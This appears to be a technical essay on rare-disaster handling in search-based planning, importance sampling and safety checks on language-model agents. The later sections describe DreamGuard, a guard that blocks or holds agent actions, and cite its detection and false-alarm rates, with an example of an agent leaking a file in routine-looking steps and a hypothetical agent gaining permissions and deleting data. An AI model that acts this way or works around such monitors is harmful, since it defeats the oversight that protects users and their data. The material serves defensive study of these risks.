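| 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 400 |
| 0.001 | 40,000 |
| 0.0001 | 4,000,000 |

If a move's prior is ten times smaller, the search takes a hundred times as many runs to visit it for the first time. A move with a prior of 0.0001 gets its first visit after about 4 million runs, but if the designer sets a minimum prior of 0.01 for all moves, it gets that visit after about 400. These figures leave out the leading move's own bonus, which raises the 400 to a little under 600 and barely changes the 4 million.

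The floor uses few runs, since a move that keeps looking 0.3 worse receives only about five visits in the first 10,000. But priors have to add up to 1, so a floor of 0.01 can cover at most 100 moves, and some games offer more than that. The designer can restrict the floor to moves that could lead to a large loss, or lower the floor. Spreading a quarter of the total prior evenly over 250 moves gives each move a prior of at least 0.001 and a first visit within about 40,000 runs.

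These figures count only the runs that reach the point where the move is available. If 1% of all runs reach that point, the search needs about 100 times as many runs in total.

Priors and bonuses also affect only choices made by the agent or an opponent. A failed migration is a chance outcome, so simulated runs of "migrate at once" will draw it one time in 1,000 whatever the value of c. Drawing it more often requires importance sampling or a similar method.

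### AlphaGo and move 78

In March 2016, DeepMind's AI program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. In Go, players compete to surround territory on a board of 361 points. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo's tree search used neural networks to select moves and evaluate positions.

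AlphaGo won the first three games. In the fourth, it had built a large area in the centre when Lee, on move 78, wedged a white stone between two black ones. AlphaGo later made some strange moves that lost points, and then resigned. The British Go Association's match report, *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, says DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis told BBC radio that move 78 was the turning point and that AlphaGo had given it a tiny probability. Google, which owns DeepMind, put the chance of anyone playing it at 1 in 10,000.

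The obvious explanation is that the low prior kept the search from examining the move. With the illustrative settings above, a move with that prior would get its first visit only after 4 million runs. AlphaGo would also have had to consider the move as a reply to one of its own moves, below the root of the tree, where fewer runs reach.

The low prior on Lee's move may not fully explain AlphaGo's loss. Google gave the same 1-in-10,000 figure for move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo found and played in a game it won, so a low prior evidently did not always keep a move out of the search. Once Lee had played his move, its prior no longer mattered, because AlphaGo's next search started from the new position. The prior could therefore explain why AlphaGo allowed the move, but not any mistakes in its replies.

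AlphaGo may instead have misevaluated the positions that followed. In the Communications of the ACM interview *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, discusses its "delusions", persistent errors in evaluating certain positions. His team collected 100 such positions, and the later AlphaZero learned to evaluate all of them correctly through ordinary training. The interview does not link these errors to move 78. If they were the cause, a higher prior would have sent more runs to the move, but those runs could still have returned the wrong value.

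Hurley (2025) reports in *Where does AlphaGo go now?* that the AlphaGo team cancelled its plans for the next day so it could look for a software fault, but found none. Ioannis Antonoglou, a team member, credited Lee's ingenuity.

Lee gave his own account at a public discussion in Seoul in March 2026, which two Korean newspapers covered. According to 동아일보's *‘알파고 10주년’ 이세돌 “AI, 그냥 신이다…인간 능력으론 한계”* (2026), he deliberately avoided the proper move, hoping to cause a bug. According to 김's *이세돌 “AI 바둑 실력은 신의 경지…한계에 빠진 인간 이끌어”* (2026), he would never have played his actual move against a human. This suggests that a good reply might have defeated it. None of these accounts includes the number of runs the search made on the move or the value they returned, so the cause remains uncertain.

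### Adapting exploration to rare disasters

Without a learned prior, the search relies on the exploration constant alone to keep unlikely branches in the tree. A tree usually contains some points where a disaster can occur and others where it cannot, so no single constant suits the whole tree. Kim and colleagues tested two ways of replacing the single constant and one way of sending more runs towards the disaster.

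Their *adaptive rule* gives the controller a small constant and a large one. At each point in the tree, the controller records the results it has obtained with each constant. It uses those results to draw a plausible average for each constant, chooses the constant with the higher draw, and adds the new result to the record. The controller can therefore explore widely near a danger and narrowly elsewhere.

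Their *mixture model* has no exploration constant. It sorts each action's results into two groups, ordinary and disastrous, and estimates each group's average result and probability. The controller then selects actions by Thompson sampling, combining the values it draws into one average per action.

The mixture model includes the disaster before it occurs in any run, but its estimates depend heavily on its starting assumptions. Kim and colleagues began as if each action had already produced 0.01 ordinary results and 0.01 disasters. In the database example, 200 uneventful runs would then reduce the average estimated chance of failure to about 1 in 20,000. Migrating at once would appear to be worth about 9.5, so the agent would skip the backup. If the designer instead started with 999 successes and one failure, taken from real records, the same 200 runs would leave the estimate at about 1 in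 1,200. Migrating at once would then appear to be worth about 1.7, so the agent would back up first.

Kim and colleagues first tested their methods on the same kind of two-action choice as in their small test of fixed constants, varying each action's chance of losing 1,000 between 0 and 10%. They compared the methods with the standard exploration bonus and with ordinary Thompson sampling, which treats all results as one group. The adaptive rule beat both in 73% of the settings, and the mixture model beat both in 78%. When one action had a 1% chance of disaster and the other had none, the adaptive rule beat the best single constant for that case, because the better constant depended on when the disaster occurred and the rule could switch between constants. However, a small fixed constant often did slightly better when only one action could end in disaster.

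The second test was a minefield of 7 by 5 squares. A rover had to cross from one corner to the opposite corner without knowing where the mines were. Mines occupied about 10% of the squares, each had up to a 10% chance of exploding when the rover entered its square, and an explosion meant a loss of 10,000. Both new methods came closer to the best possible result than the alternatives, especially with few simulated runs. Most of the other methods caught up given enough runs, but the search with a small fixed constant of 100 remained far behind even with the largest number of runs.

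In the third test, five unmanned aircraft shared an area about a mile across, and one of them lost its GPS signal. The planner had to reroute that aircraft. The reward was 100 for each waypoint the aircraft passed, and the penalty was 10,000 if it came too close to another aircraft. The table compares each method's return with the average of all six.

| Method | Return relative to the average |
|---|---|
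| Fixed constant of 100 | −72% |
| Ordinary Thompson sampling | −15% |
| Fixed constant of 10,000 | +17% |
| Best single constant | +18% |
| Adaptive rule | +24% |
| Mixture model | +28% |

Most of the improvement came from avoiding a constant that was far too small. An engineer with a working tree search could get much of the benefit by matching the constant to the largest possible loss before trying the adaptive rule.

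### Splitting runs that approach a disaster

Kim and colleagues also adapted *splitting*, a technique from the simulation of rare events. It does extra runs of situations that are already close to the disaster.

1. The designer chooses warning levels on the way to the disaster. For the aircraft, these were distances of 500 and 200 feet from another aircraft.
2. The controller starts simulated runs as usual.
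3. When a run reaches the first level, the controller makes copies of it and continues each copy separately, with its own chance events.
4. If a copy reaches the next level, the controller copies it again. Otherwise, the copy runs to its end without further copying.
5. The controller averages the results of the copies and passes that average up the tree, so that copying does not make the disaster look more likely.

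In the aircraft test, splitting improved every method's return by 2% to 16% and changed the computing time by no more than 10%. The adaptive rule gained the most. Kim and colleagues chose the levels and the number of copies by trying several combinations, and warn that performance is sensitive to both.

Suppose the database failure happens in two stages. The disk fills up in 1 in 50 migrations, and 1 in 20 of those then loses the data, so the overall chance is still 1 in 1,000. About 4 of 200 runs will reach a full disk. If the controller turns each of them into 10 copies, it gets about 40 continuations and finds two failures on average, instead of the 0.2 that ordinary runs would find. The chance of missing the failure falls from 82% to about 20%, and the controller does about 36 additional partial runs.

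Splitting needs a warning stage that happens fairly often. If the migration succeeds or fails in a single random event, there is nothing to copy.

### Getting a language model to propose the failure

When a language model generates the branches, none of these rules can keep a disaster that the model has not proposed. Asking for more continuations is an inefficient way to get one. Suppose a migration destroys the data once in 1,000 runs, a full disk causes one in ten of those failures, and the model proposes failures as often as they occur. If the prompt asks what happens after the migration starts, the full disk will come up in about one answer in 10,000. If the prompt instead states that the migration destroyed the data and asks for the cause, the full disk should come up in about one answer in ten.

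Because the second prompt assumes a failure, a cause that appears in a tenth of the answers accounts for a tenth of failures, not a tenth of migrations. The controller has to multiply that share by the overall failure rate, which gives 1 in 10,000 for the full disk. Without this step, the estimate would be a thousand times too high. The overall rate should come from records where possible, because the answers to this prompt don't show how often migrations fail.

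A designer can also add known failures to the tree directly. These might include a full disk, a corrupted file and a lost connection, all taken from an incident log. The controller would include them for every migration, even if the model didn't mention them. The list will miss new kinds of failure, so prompting the model is still useful.

A catch-all branch can cover whatever the model and the list leave out. If records show one failure in 1,000 migrations and the named causes account for 60% of that risk, the controller can add a branch for "data lost for any other reason" with a probability of 0.0004. This is above the loss-scaled rule's limit of 0.0003, so the controller must keep this branch too. It cannot check the branch in much detail, but keeping it means that the comparison between migrating and backing up includes the rest of the expected loss.

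### Looking past a large loss

A controller can keep a branch with a disaster in the search tree and still go wrong if it stops searching at the disaster. People make this mistake when they plan. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had volunteers plan two to eight moves through a network of six states. Each move had a known gain or loss. The largest gain was 140, and the largest loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group.

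In one three-move problem, the best route for the first group lost 70, then lost 20, then gained 140, for a total of 50. The volunteers found this route, but when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the large loss and missed the gain that followed. According to statistical models of their choices, they often stopped evaluating a sequence once it reached a large loss. Of 46 volunteers, 40 were more likely to stop there than elsewhere. They stopped there no less often when doing so reduced their winnings, and a general tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains did not explain the effect. *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* later replicated the basic finding.

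A search controller will make the same mistake if its designer tells it to stop expanding any branch whose running total falls below some level. It could also learn to do this from examples of human planning. Suppose that after a failed migration the agent could restore the data from the old server's disk, reducing the loss from 10,000 to 50. Migrating at once would then be worth 9.94, and the backup would be unnecessary. A controller that stops at "data destroyed" never reaches the recovery. It would also miss anything that made the loss worse, such as an automatic job that copied the damaged files over the last good version.

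Utility pruning avoids this error because it accounts for the best outcome still possible. With 70 lost and two moves left, a volunteer could in principle still gain 280, so the rule would not prune the route. For the database, the controller should continue the failure branch until the agent can no longer change the size of the loss.

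## Simulating rare branches more often than they occur

If the probability and loss of a failure are known, a controller can use both directly to calculate the average loss. Often it has only a simulator in which failure results from many small chance events, so a failure counts toward the average only when a simulated run happens to produce one. *Importance sampling* makes failures common in the simulation, then corrects the average to reflect the real odds.

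### Changing the odds and correcting for it

Let p be the real probability of an outcome and q the probability that the controller uses when it simulates. The controller draws outcomes at the rates given by q, multiplies each result by a *weight* of p/q, and averages:

estimate = (1/n) × (sum of result × p/q over n runs)

Suppose the controller makes half of its simulated migrations fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and adds −10,000 × 0.002 = −20 to the sum. Each success has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 and adds 19.98. Half the runs give −20 and half give 19.98, so the average is −0.01, the correct value of migrating at once.

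The correction works as long as q is above zero for every outcome that could really happen and affects the average. An outcome that comes up with probability q and has a weight of p/q contributes q × (p/q) × result on average, which equals p × result, the same as in ordinary sampling.

The choice of q affects how widely the estimates scatter. With 200 ordinary runs, the typical error is about 22, far more than the difference of 7 between the two actions. If q makes half of the 200 runs fail, the typical error is about 1.4, which ordinary sampling would need about 50,000 runs to match. The chance that the search wrongly ranks migrating as the better action falls from 82% to less than one in a million. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) describes choosing a q that keeps the scatter low as the main design problem.

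### The best sampling rates

The scatter is smallest when q is proportional to an outcome's probability times the absolute value of its result. In the database example, these products are 9.99 for success and 10 for failure, so making half the runs fail is almost optimal. If the loss were only 1,000, the product for failure would be 1, and the best failure rate in simulation would be about 9%.

A planner often samples a starting situation and then simulates what follows, so the same situation can end well in one run and badly in another. Luo and colleagues prove that the best q is then proportional to

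p × √(mean² + variance)

where the mean and variance describe the results of runs that start from that situation. A situation with a mild average can therefore still deserve many runs if a few of them end very badly.

Nobody knows these means and variances exactly in advance, because they are close to what the search is meant to estimate. Designers estimate them from earlier simulations or set q by judgement, and the weights keep the average correct even if q is not the best choice.

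The best q also depends on what the runs are for. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) considers which practice scenarios to give a robot during training. The best rate for each scenario depends on how strongly it would change the robot's learned behaviour, and a score for the risk of failure may rank the scenarios differently.

### A tiger behind the unlikely door

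Luo and colleagues tested this on a small problem called AsymmetricTiger. A tiger is behind the left door with probability 0.99 and behind the right door with probability 0.01. An agent gains 10 if it opens the door without the tiger. It loses 100 if it opens the left door and finds the tiger, but 10,000 if it opens the right door and finds the tiger. The agent can also listen, which has a reward of −1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem starts again.

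*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) defines a scenario as a starting state and a list of random numbers that determine every later chance event, so the planner can compare actions under the same luck. IS-DESPOT, a version with importance sampling that has been compared with DESPOT, draws its scenarios from q and weights each gain or loss according to the chance events up to that point.

To set q, Luo and colleagues ran the ordinary planner many times and recorded how it did with the tiger in each position.

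| Tiger's position | p | Mean result | Variance | √(mean² + variance) | q | Weight p/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.99 | 4.36 | 7.34 | 5.13 | 0.40 | 2.475 |
| Right | 0.01 | −65.84 | 566,978.9 | 755.9 | 0.60 | 0.0167 |

Multiplying p by the square root gives 5.08 for the left and 7.56 for the right, and dividing each by their sum gives the sampling rates of 0.40 and 0.60. Most of the increase for the right door comes from the variance. If the sampling rates used only the means, the tiger would be on the right in only 13% of scenarios, because the agent usually avoided it and the average result was not very bad.

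With 500 scenarios and up to one second of planning per step, DESPOT averaged a total reward of −2.20. POMCP, a form of Monte Carlo tree search for situations the agent cannot fully observe, averaged −5.60. The two versions of IS-DESPOT averaged 3.70 and 3.75. Both played close to the best possible level with 32 scenarios, while DESPOT fell short even with 500.

Five hundred scenarios are probably too few for a 1-in-100 event because the event can become rarer after the agent listens. If the agent hears the tiger on the left, the probability that the tiger is on the right falls to about 1 in 560, and a new set of 500 ordinary scenarios has a 41% chance of leaving that possibility out. The right door then looks safe, although opening it has an expected value of about −7.8. Applying the same square-root factors to the new probability puts the tiger on the right in about 21% of scenarios, and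 fewer than 1 in 1,000 sets of 32 would leave it out.

### Results on larger problems

Luo and colleagues ran the same comparison on four larger tasks. The table gives average total rewards, so higher is better.

| Task | POMCP | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT | IS-DESPOT, normalised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding a collision | −4.19 | −1.05 | −0.87 | −0.44 |
| Robot finding landmines | −17.11 | −11.09 | −3.45 | −3.69 |
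| Robot collecting rock samples | 15.32 | 18.37 | 18.30 | 18.68 |
| Pocman, a version of Pac-Man | 294.16 | 317.90 | 315.13 | 326.92 |

The gain is clearest in the landmine task. Each square of a 10 by 10 field has a 5% chance of containing a mine, the robot's readings of neighbouring squares are 90% accurate, and stepping on a mine loses 1,000. IS-DESPOT did better because it set off fewer mines. The rock-sampling task has no rare disaster, and importance sampling made no clear difference there. In the original tiger problem, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door and both mistakes lose 100, so the best q is the same as p and importance sampling doesn't help.

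*Normalising* the weights means dividing the weighted sum by their total instead of by the number of runs. Suppose that 110 of the 200 scenarios in the database example happen to be failures, although the expected number under q is 100. The weights then add up to only 180, so the plain formula gives backing up a value of 6.30, even though its value is 7 in every scenario. Dividing by 180 instead of 200 restores the 7. Normalising introduces a small bias that shrinks as the number of runs grows, but it often reduces the scatter by more than the bias it adds, which probably explains the better result on Pocman.

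For these tests, Luo and colleagues learned q from 50,000 offline simulations per task. They described each situation by a few features, such as the distance to the nearest mine, grouped similar situations, and calculated the mean and variance of the results in each group. On Pocman, they also tried setting q by hand, raising the chance that a ghost gives chase by the same amount at every distance. That version averaged 317.02, no better than ordinary DESPOT. The learned q also raised that chance, but by an amount that depended on the distance.

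Luo and colleagues designed q by hand for a small self-driving vehicle among pedestrians. They looked at near-collisions under DESPOT and found three events that it had failed to sample: a pedestrian suddenly changing direction, the brakes failing for several steps in a row, and a distracted pedestrian walking into the vehicle. They raised the sampling rates of all three. In 15,000 simulated trials with each planner, DESPOT's collision rate was nearly four times that of IS-DESPOT, the version with importance sampling, while travel times and smoothness were similar. In one staged encounter with the real vehicle, a pedestrian turned abruptly towards a garage. DESPOT had sped up and needed an emergency stop, while IS-DESPOT had held its speed and slowed down in time.

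Setting q by hand is harder in dense traffic, where the dangerous behaviour changes from moment to moment. *LEADER* (Danesh, Cai and Hsu, 2022) trains a neural network to choose q for the current situation. The network and the planner have opposing objectives. The network raises the sampling rates of the nearby road users' routes that most reduce the planner's expected reward, and the planner searches for the best response. The planner still weights its samples by p/q to correct its estimates. In simulations of three real locations, including the Magic Roundabout in Swindon, LEADER drove more safely, efficiently and smoothly than the alternatives tested.

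*Hi-Drive* (2024) uses importance sampling at a later stage. After its tree search, it resamples the scenarios to focus on key driving events, then compares detailed trajectories across all of them. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) scales up that planner to search more than 10,000 futures within 14 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Faster search reduces the need to raise the odds of a 1-in-1,000 event, which would appear about ten times in 10,000 futures sampled at their normal odds. A 1-in-100,000 event would still usually be missing.

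### Keeping track of unlikely faults

Thrun and colleagues' particle filter applies the same idea to a robot's current state. The filter oversamples a state according to its *risk*, their term for the harm from losing track of it.

The risk calculation uses two versions of every state. In one, the robot's estimate of its state is roughly right, and it takes the action with the lowest expected cost. In the other, the estimate is wrong, and the robot takes a mixture of random actions and the worst possible ones. At each step, there is a small chance of switching between versions. A standard planning calculation gives the expected future cost of each version, and the risk is the difference between the two costs. A broken wheel therefore has little risk, however unusual it is, if it doesn't change how the robot should drive.

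They tested this on data from Pearl, a robot that assisted residents of a care home in Pennsylvania. The robot was not allowed to cross some boundaries in the crowded dining room because it could have hurt people there. In the test, the filter had to work out the robot's position after a sudden move to an unknown place. It needed an average of 89 sensor readings at one high-risk place and 203 at another, while an ordinary filter needed 120 and 301. The improvement at a third place was smaller and could be due to chance. A simple planner that assumed the robot was at its most likely position crossed the forbidden boundaries 57 times with the new filter and 96 times with the ordinary one.

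In the simulated rover test described earlier, the ordinary filter still made errors with 100,000 guesses. Dearden, Willeke and colleagues (2004), in *Real-time Fault Detection and Situational Awareness for Rovers*, describe that result more cautiously, saying that the filter found the faults after a slight delay. With fewer guesses, its most likely state never changed from normal, because the few guesses that reached a fault state usually had the wrong fault and the filter soon discarded them. The risk-sensitive filter identified the correct faults with as few as 100 guesses.

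The resulting set of guesses does not show how likely each state is. If a fault has a probability of 1 in 1,000 but a risk 1,000 times that of normal operation, about half the guesses will contain the fault. A planner that needs the actual probability has to divide each guess's share by its risk.

### Why people may imagine extreme events too often

Lieder and colleagues call their strategy of favouring extreme outcomes *utility-weighted sampling*, and propose that human memory works in a similar way. For a choice between two actions, the most useful outcomes to imagine are those where the actions differ most in utility, so the strategy samples each outcome in proportion to its probability times that difference.

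In the database example, migrating beats backing up by 3 if it works and falls short by 10,007 if it fails. Multiplied by their probabilities, these differences are about 3 and 10. A person should imagine the outcomes in proportion to these products, which means imagining failure about 77% of the time. Each outcome's weight is inversely proportional to its difference, so all imagined outcomes have the same influence after weighting, and the person can just count which action wins more often. This gives the correct choice, backing up, 77% of the time with one imagined outcome and about 92% of the time with five. With ordinary sampling, a single imagined outcome would be a failure only once in 1,000 times.

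The method normalises its weights, which biases its estimates when there are few samples. In the Russian roulette example, a person who imagines only one outcome almost always imagines death, and the estimate is then the full loss of a billion, six times the average loss. For a one-in-a-million disaster of the same size, the estimate from one sample is about a million times too large. Lieder and colleagues accept this bias because it reduces the scatter and often leads to better decisions. The bias can also cause unnecessary caution. If a failed migration loses only 1,000, migrating is the better choice, but a person who imagines one outcome will back up about 25% of the time. With five outcomes, this falls to about 10%.

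To test the theory, they asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of a list of events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. After excluding 22 who failed attention checks, they found that people tended to overestimate more extreme events by more, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events. The average estimate was about 160 times the true figure for murder and about 10 times for suicide, while people slightly underestimated headaches. This fits the theory but does not establish the cause, because murder is also much rarer than headaches and gets far more news coverage, and either difference could lead people to overestimate it.

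### When importance sampling goes wrong

**The designer may oversample the wrong failure.** Suppose a full disk causes one in ten database failures and a corrupted file causes the rest. A designer who knows only about full disks makes half the simulated migrations fail from a full disk. This halves the sampling rate of everything else, including corrupted files. The chance that 200 runs contain no corrupted file is then 91%, compared with 84% under ordinary sampling. If no run contains one, migrating appears to be worth about 9, and the system migrates when it should back up.

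The results give no sign of the problem. About 100 of the 200 runs end in failure, so the search seems to have examined the danger thoroughly. Engineers often monitor the *effective sample size*, which falls when a few weights dominate the total:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Here, every observed failure has the same weight, so the measure gives the failures a perfect score even though 90% of the danger is missing from the sample. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, warn that observed weights can never show that a search has missed no failures. An engineer therefore needs to compare q with an independent list of causes, such as an incident log.

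**The weights can become very large.** If the 200 runs do contain one corrupted file, it has a weight of about 2 and lowers the estimate by 100, twice as much as a failure would in ordinary sampling. The effect is much worse over several steps because the weights multiply. In the guarantee that Luo and colleagues prove for IS-DESPOT, the possible error grows with the largest weight. That weight is the largest one-step ratio of p to q, raised to the power of the number of steps, so a ratio of 2 becomes 1,024 after ten steps.

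Weights also multiply across independent events. Suppose ten road users nearly always behave normally, and a planner makes each behave dangerously half the time. All ten then behave normally in only one simulated run in 1,024, although they usually do on a real road. A search of 200 runs would probably never include ordinary traffic. Making one road user dangerous in each run would be safer.

A designer can also limit the weights by drawing some runs at their real probabilities. If a quarter of all runs are drawn this way, every outcome's sampling rate is at least a quarter of its real probability. No weight can then exceed 4, provided the controller calculates the weights from the combined sampling rates. This does not make an overlooked danger easy to find.

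**The controller omits the weights.** If half the simulated migrations fail and the controller takes an unweighted average, it values migrating at −4,995, as if every second migration destroyed the data. With a loss of 10,000, it would still make the right choice, so a test on that case would not reveal the mistake. With a loss of 1,000, it would value migrating at −495 instead of 8.99 and always back up.

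A system can also weight the average correctly but omit the weights elsewhere. With a loss of 10,000, CVaR over the worst 1% should be −991, but it comes out at −10,000 if the controller takes the worst 1% of its runs without weighting them. Training a value estimate on the same runs or reading a failure rate from the log would cause the same error if the weights were left out. The log should record each run's weight next to its result.

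Weighting cannot correct a wrong p. It only makes the estimate settle faster on the wrong value.

### Sampling very rare outputs from language models

Huge weights are a particular problem for language models, which build an answer from many small random choices. If q lowers the probability of every word in a 50-word answer by 10%, that answer has a weight of almost 200. Angell and colleagues found harmful answers with an altered model, but setting up that model requires examples of the harmful behaviour, which are hard to obtain if the behaviour occurs once in a billion answers.

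Yang and colleagues avoid the need for examples of the rare event by training a copy of the model to produce it more often, using a signal available before the event has ever occurred. Suppose the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data. The signal could be the probability that the agent issues a delete command, which it must do for the event to happen. Some runs will contain only harmless deletions and be wasted. It would be much worse if the signal left out some of the ways the agent could delete the data, because runs that used them would be undersampled and have huge weights.

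The training also penalises the copy for moving too far from the original model, so that the copy does not keep producing the same few failures. The penalty increases when the effective sample size falls too low and decreases when it rises. After training, the method samples answers from the copy and weights each one by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models.

Yang and colleagues tested this method on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most of the events were a particular word or word fragment appearing in the output, which let them calculate accurate reference probabilities down to about 1 in a billion. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, in outputs of 50 word fragments, the method needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the right answer 95% of the time, while ordinary sampling needed about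 92 million. Including training, the method used roughly 950 times less computing than ordinary sampling.

Training is not worthwhile for more common events. When the event was three given words appearing in order, with a probability of about 2.6 in 1,000, the whole method took about 60 times as much computing as ordinary sampling. The two took about the same amount at 3 in 100,000, and at 1 in a million ordinary sampling took about 35 times as much as the method. An engineer facing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, as in the database example, could therefore use a hand-set q or ordinary sampling rather than train a special copy of the model. The method was also less effective when three words could appear in any order, because the copy had to cover many more ways the event could happen. An agent can usually destroy a database in more than one way, so its failures may be more like the any-order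 case.

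## Checking a branch once it has been kept

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 describes migrations in general. Checking means looking for evidence about the particular migration the agent is about to start, so the controller can raise or lower that figure before acting.

### The steps of a check

1. *State the event that would cause the loss.* "The migration goes wrong" is too vague to test. "The agent deletes the old copy while the new copy is incomplete" is specific, and it identifies the step that nobody can undo.
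2. *Find what would distinguish that event from an ordinary migration.* The best signs are common before failures and rare otherwise. Too little free space on the new disk is a good sign. A slow transfer is a poor one if successful migrations are slow just as often.
3. *Gather that evidence.* The controller can search further from that point in the tree, run a detailed simulator, get a score from a second evaluator (another program or model that judges the same situation), or look at the real system. Reading the disk's free space takes a moment and doesn't depend on anyone's model of migrations, so it should usually come first.
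4. *Act on the result.* If failure is now too unlikely to affect the choice, the controller discards the branch. If failure is likely, the controller changes the plan, for example by backing up or clearing the disk. If the evidence is unclear, the agent can ask a person, or delay if waiting will bring better evidence.

### What an imperfect check is worth

Suppose a check detects 99% of the migrations that would fail and raises a false alarm on 1% of those that would succeed. The agent backs up after an alarm and otherwise migrates at once. Out of 100,000 migrations, 100 would fail. The check catches 99 of them and raises 999 false alarms, so only about 9% of its 1,098 alarms are real.

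The check can be worth running even if it raises ten false alarms for every real one, because a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary backup, which gives up 3. Compared with always backing up, the agent gains 3 on each of the 98,901 successful migrations that raise no alarm and loses 10,007 on the one failure that the check misses. The average gain is 2.87 per migration before any deduction for running the check, close to the 2.997 that a perfect check would gain.

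With 70% detection and the same false-alarm rate, the check misses 30 failures instead of one. An agent that follows it averages 6.96, slightly less than the 7 it would get by always backing up. A clear result lowers the chance of failure only to about 1 in 3,298, which is still above the 1 in 3,337 threshold for a worthwhile backup, so the controller cannot discard the branch whatever the check finds.

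For a detection rate d, a false-alarm rate f and a loss L, following the check instead of always backing up changes the average result by

0.999 × (1 − f) × 3 − 0.001 × (1 − d) × (L + 7)

Only the second term, which covers missed failures, grows with the loss.

| Loss | Cost of one more percentage point of misses | Cost of one more percentage point of false alarms | Detection needed, with 1% false alarms |
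|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 70.4% |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 97.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.00 | 0.03 | 99.7% |

When losses are extreme, an engineer should accept many more false alarms to reduce misses, which matter far more. At a loss of 1 million, a check with 99% detection and 1% false alarms is about 7 worse than always backing up. A more sensitive setting, with 99.9% detection and 20% false alarms, is about 1.4 better than always backing up.

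Alarms can still make a check not worth using, because an alarm may lead to more than a backup. If a person has to investigate every alarm, the original check with 99% detection stops being worthwhile when an investigation costs more than about 261. With 10% false alarms, that limit falls to about 26. People also stop paying attention to alarms. If a tired engineer approves 30% of the flagged migrations without looking, the agent would do better to always back up.

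False alarms also matter more when the agent would migrate by default. At a loss of 1,000, the same check stops being useful once the false alarm rate exceeds about 33%. If the loss is 10,000 but only one migration in a million fails, even a 1% false alarm rate loses about three times as much as the check saves.

### DreamGuard

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) provides measured rates to use in this calculation. It describes a guard program that checks each action a language-model agent proposes and returns *pass*, *block* or *hold*. *Pass* lets the action run, *block* prevents it, and *hold* interrupts the agent when the evidence is weaker or when risk has built up over several steps. The paper's example of this build-up is an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and then creates a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they leak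 the file.

DreamGuard keeps a fixed-size summary of the run so far and predicts how the proposed action would change it. From that prediction it computes one score for immediate harm and another for risk that is building up. It blocks the action if the immediate-harm score is high enough, and holds it if that score combined with recent values of the other passes a separate threshold. Predicting the action's effect seems to reduce false alarms. On one test set, a version that scored only the current situation detected about as many unsafe runs but raised false alarms on 25.4% of safe ones, compared with 9.8% for the full version.

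Lin and colleagues trained the guard and set its thresholds on one collection of agent runs, SafetyDrift, then used the same thresholds on three others. The last column shows what a check with those rates would add in the database example, compared with always backing up.

| Test set | Unsafe runs detected | False alarms on safe runs | Time per action | Value in the database example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
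| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 27 ms | 2.52 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 34 ms | −0.20 |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 23 ms | 0.01 |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 16 ms | 0.42 |

The guard is very fast, while two alternatives that have a language model reason about each action took 5 to 19 seconds. But the guard's detection rates outside SafetyDrift are too low for it to replace a backup, and at a loss of 1 million even its SafetyDrift rates would be far too low. The SafetyDrift rates are also uncertain, because the test probably had only 27 unsafe runs (every SafetyDrift percentage in the comparison is a multiple of 1/27). A guard that catches 26 of 27 could have a true detection rate as low as 81%.

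The detection figures may also overstate how well the guard works, because Lin and colleagues count an unsafe run as detected if the guard intervenes at any point, even after the harm. On ASSE-Security, the guard intervened before the harmful step in 34.8% of unsafe runs. Intervening at that step would also have been in time, but some of the other detections may have come too late.

The guard's designers choose its thresholds from the scores of safe runs, to keep false alarms near a target rate. This method is simple and needs no examples of disasters, but it doesn't account for the possible loss. For the database, a designer should set a much lower threshold for commands that could destroy the only copy than for commands the agent can reverse.

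Lin and colleagues also tested DreamGuard on a working GPT-5.1 agent over 100 tasks. With DreamGuard, 73% of unsafe tasks ended safely, up from 19% without a guard, while completion of harmless tasks fell only from 94% to 90%. With the next best guard, 67% of unsafe tasks ended safely, which is three fewer tasks, and the completion rate for harmless tasks was the same. DreamGuard does not suggest a safer action, so the designer must decide what happens after a hold. In the database example, the obvious response is to make a backup.

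### Agents that have a simulator but use it badly

A guard checks every action, but an agent with an optional simulator must decide when to use it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models this choice in four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating to a place, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving box-pushing puzzles. The simulator was an exact copy of the task environment, so its predictions were correct. The table shows five of the models.

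| Model | Tasks in which it simulated anything | Success without the simulator | Success with the simulator available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator available. Requiring them to simulate before acting lowered average success further. Runs with more simulation also failed more often, although this may be partly because struggling agents simulate more. Many agents kept replanning after each simulation without making progress.

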